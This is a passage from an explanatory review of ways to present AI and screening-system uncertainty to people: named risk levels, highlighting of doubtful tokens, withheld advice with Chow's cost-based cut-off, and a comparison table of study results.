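The levels separate women's risks well, but their names can be misread in a new way. "High" means high compared with other mammograms, and about 93% of the women at this level had no cancer found. A woman who sees "high" on her report could easily think she probably has cancer.

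Radiologists still recalled almost one in ten women at the low level, although very few of them had cancer. Haslam suggests that many radiologists don't know the numbers behind the levels, and calculates that recalling fewer women at the two lowest levels could cut total recalls by up to half. But 7% of the cancers were in women at those levels. The true share may be higher, because the study counted only cancers confirmed by biopsy within six months, and doctors biopsy few women they consider safe.

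Categories also hide differences between the cases within them. In the Korean screening data described earlier, the cancer rate was 29% for scores of 50 to 69 and 96% for scores of 90 or more. A single "high" category starting at 50 would give all these women the same label, but would separate a woman who scored 49 from one who scored 50. Adding the observed rate, as in "High: cancer in 7 of 100 women", would correct the misleading name but would not restore the lost detail.

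Haslam did not test whether radiologists make better decisions with levels than with scores. Graded alarms have sometimes worked better than on/off alarms, but that comparison doesn't include a percentage.

### Highlighting

Highlighting can show which parts of a long answer might be wrong, which a single percentage can't. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, tested two kinds of highlighting with 30 programmers using a tool that writes code. One kind marked the tokens the model had been least likely to produce, and the other marked the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit.

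Marking the likely edits helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted changes, and they preferred it. Marking the improbable tokens was no better than marking nothing. That method might mark an unusual but harmless variable name and miss a common mistake, whereas predicting edits indicates where people need to change the code. A developer who wants to offer this display needs a way to predict people's corrections, in addition to the model's own probabilities.

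Sofia Spatharioti and colleagues had more success with confidence-based highlighting in a search tool that used a language model. Participants who used the tool to research and compare products relied on it too much when its information was wrong. In a second experiment, participants who saw colours marking information that might be wrong noticed errors much more often and made more accurate decisions. The task may explain the different result, since a shopper can easily look up a doubtful fact about a product, while a line of code may be unusual without being wrong.

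Highlighting may also make people think that someone has checked the unmarked text. If an answer contains ten errors and the colours mark six, a reader who checks only the marked passages will miss the other four. Both studies compared highlighting with plain text, so they can't show whether highlighting works better than a percentage.

### Withheld advice

A machine can also give no advice when its confidence is below a cut-off. If the machine in the example with Anna and Ben answers only its 60 "high" cases, its errors fall from 20 to 3, but its right answers fall from 80 to 57. Someone has to decide the other 40 cases without its advice.

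The right cut-off depends on the costs, as C. K. Chow showed in 1970. If a wrong answer costs 1, a withheld answer costs *d* and a right answer costs nothing, a machine with a probability *p* of being right should answer when

1 − p < d

Suppose a withheld answer leads to ten minutes of checking and a wrong one leads to 100 minutes of repairs. Then *d* is 0.1, and the machine should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This rule requires calibrated scores, and it applies the developer's estimate of these losses to every user.

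Withholding advice on doubtful cases can help people who ignore confidence scores. If Anna would otherwise accept all the advice, she now has to decide those cases herself, and she gets five more right. Ben gets one fewer right, and he can't use the machine's answer as he could if it were shown with a low percentage.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better for hard pictures with the longest lists. On these pictures in their experiment, people without advice were right 52% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw the top answer and its percentage. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, by Varun Babbar and colleagues, combines lists with withholding, so the machine gives a list in some cases and leaves others to the expert. People benefited from the lists, but Cresswell and colleagues object that Babbar's team chose the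 test pictures by hand.

Users can also misread the absence of advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) studies a machine that sometimes shows the message "No advice available", and argues that users always assume some reason for the missing advice. They might think the case is difficult, the software has failed or there is nothing to worry about. The last assumption is dangerous in medicine. The British mammogram readers described earlier found far fewer of the cancers their program had left unmarked than they did without the program. In that program, no mark meant a low score rather than withheld advice. A program that leaves the screen blank when it is unsure would look the same, so it needs to display a message that it has not assessed the image.

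### Comparisons with a percentage

Many of these experiments show that a display can be better than nothing, but few show that it is better than a percentage.

| Display | Tested against a percentage | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets | Better on some hard pictures, worse on easy distorted ones (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues) | Better than no help or fixed lists of three (Cresswell and colleagues) |
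| Counts | Better on written puzzles (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage) | |
| Dots | Better than sentences giving a probability (Fernandes and colleagues) | Slightly better than a smooth curve (Kay and colleagues) |
| Named categories | Not tested by Haslam | |
| Highlighting | Not tested by Vasconcelos or Spatharioti and their colleagues | Better than plain text, except when it marked improbable code |
| Withheld advice | No advice did better on the hardest pictures (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues) | |

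Only two experiments in the middle column, those on pictures and buses, measured decisions made with a machine's predictions, and neither tested professionals at work.
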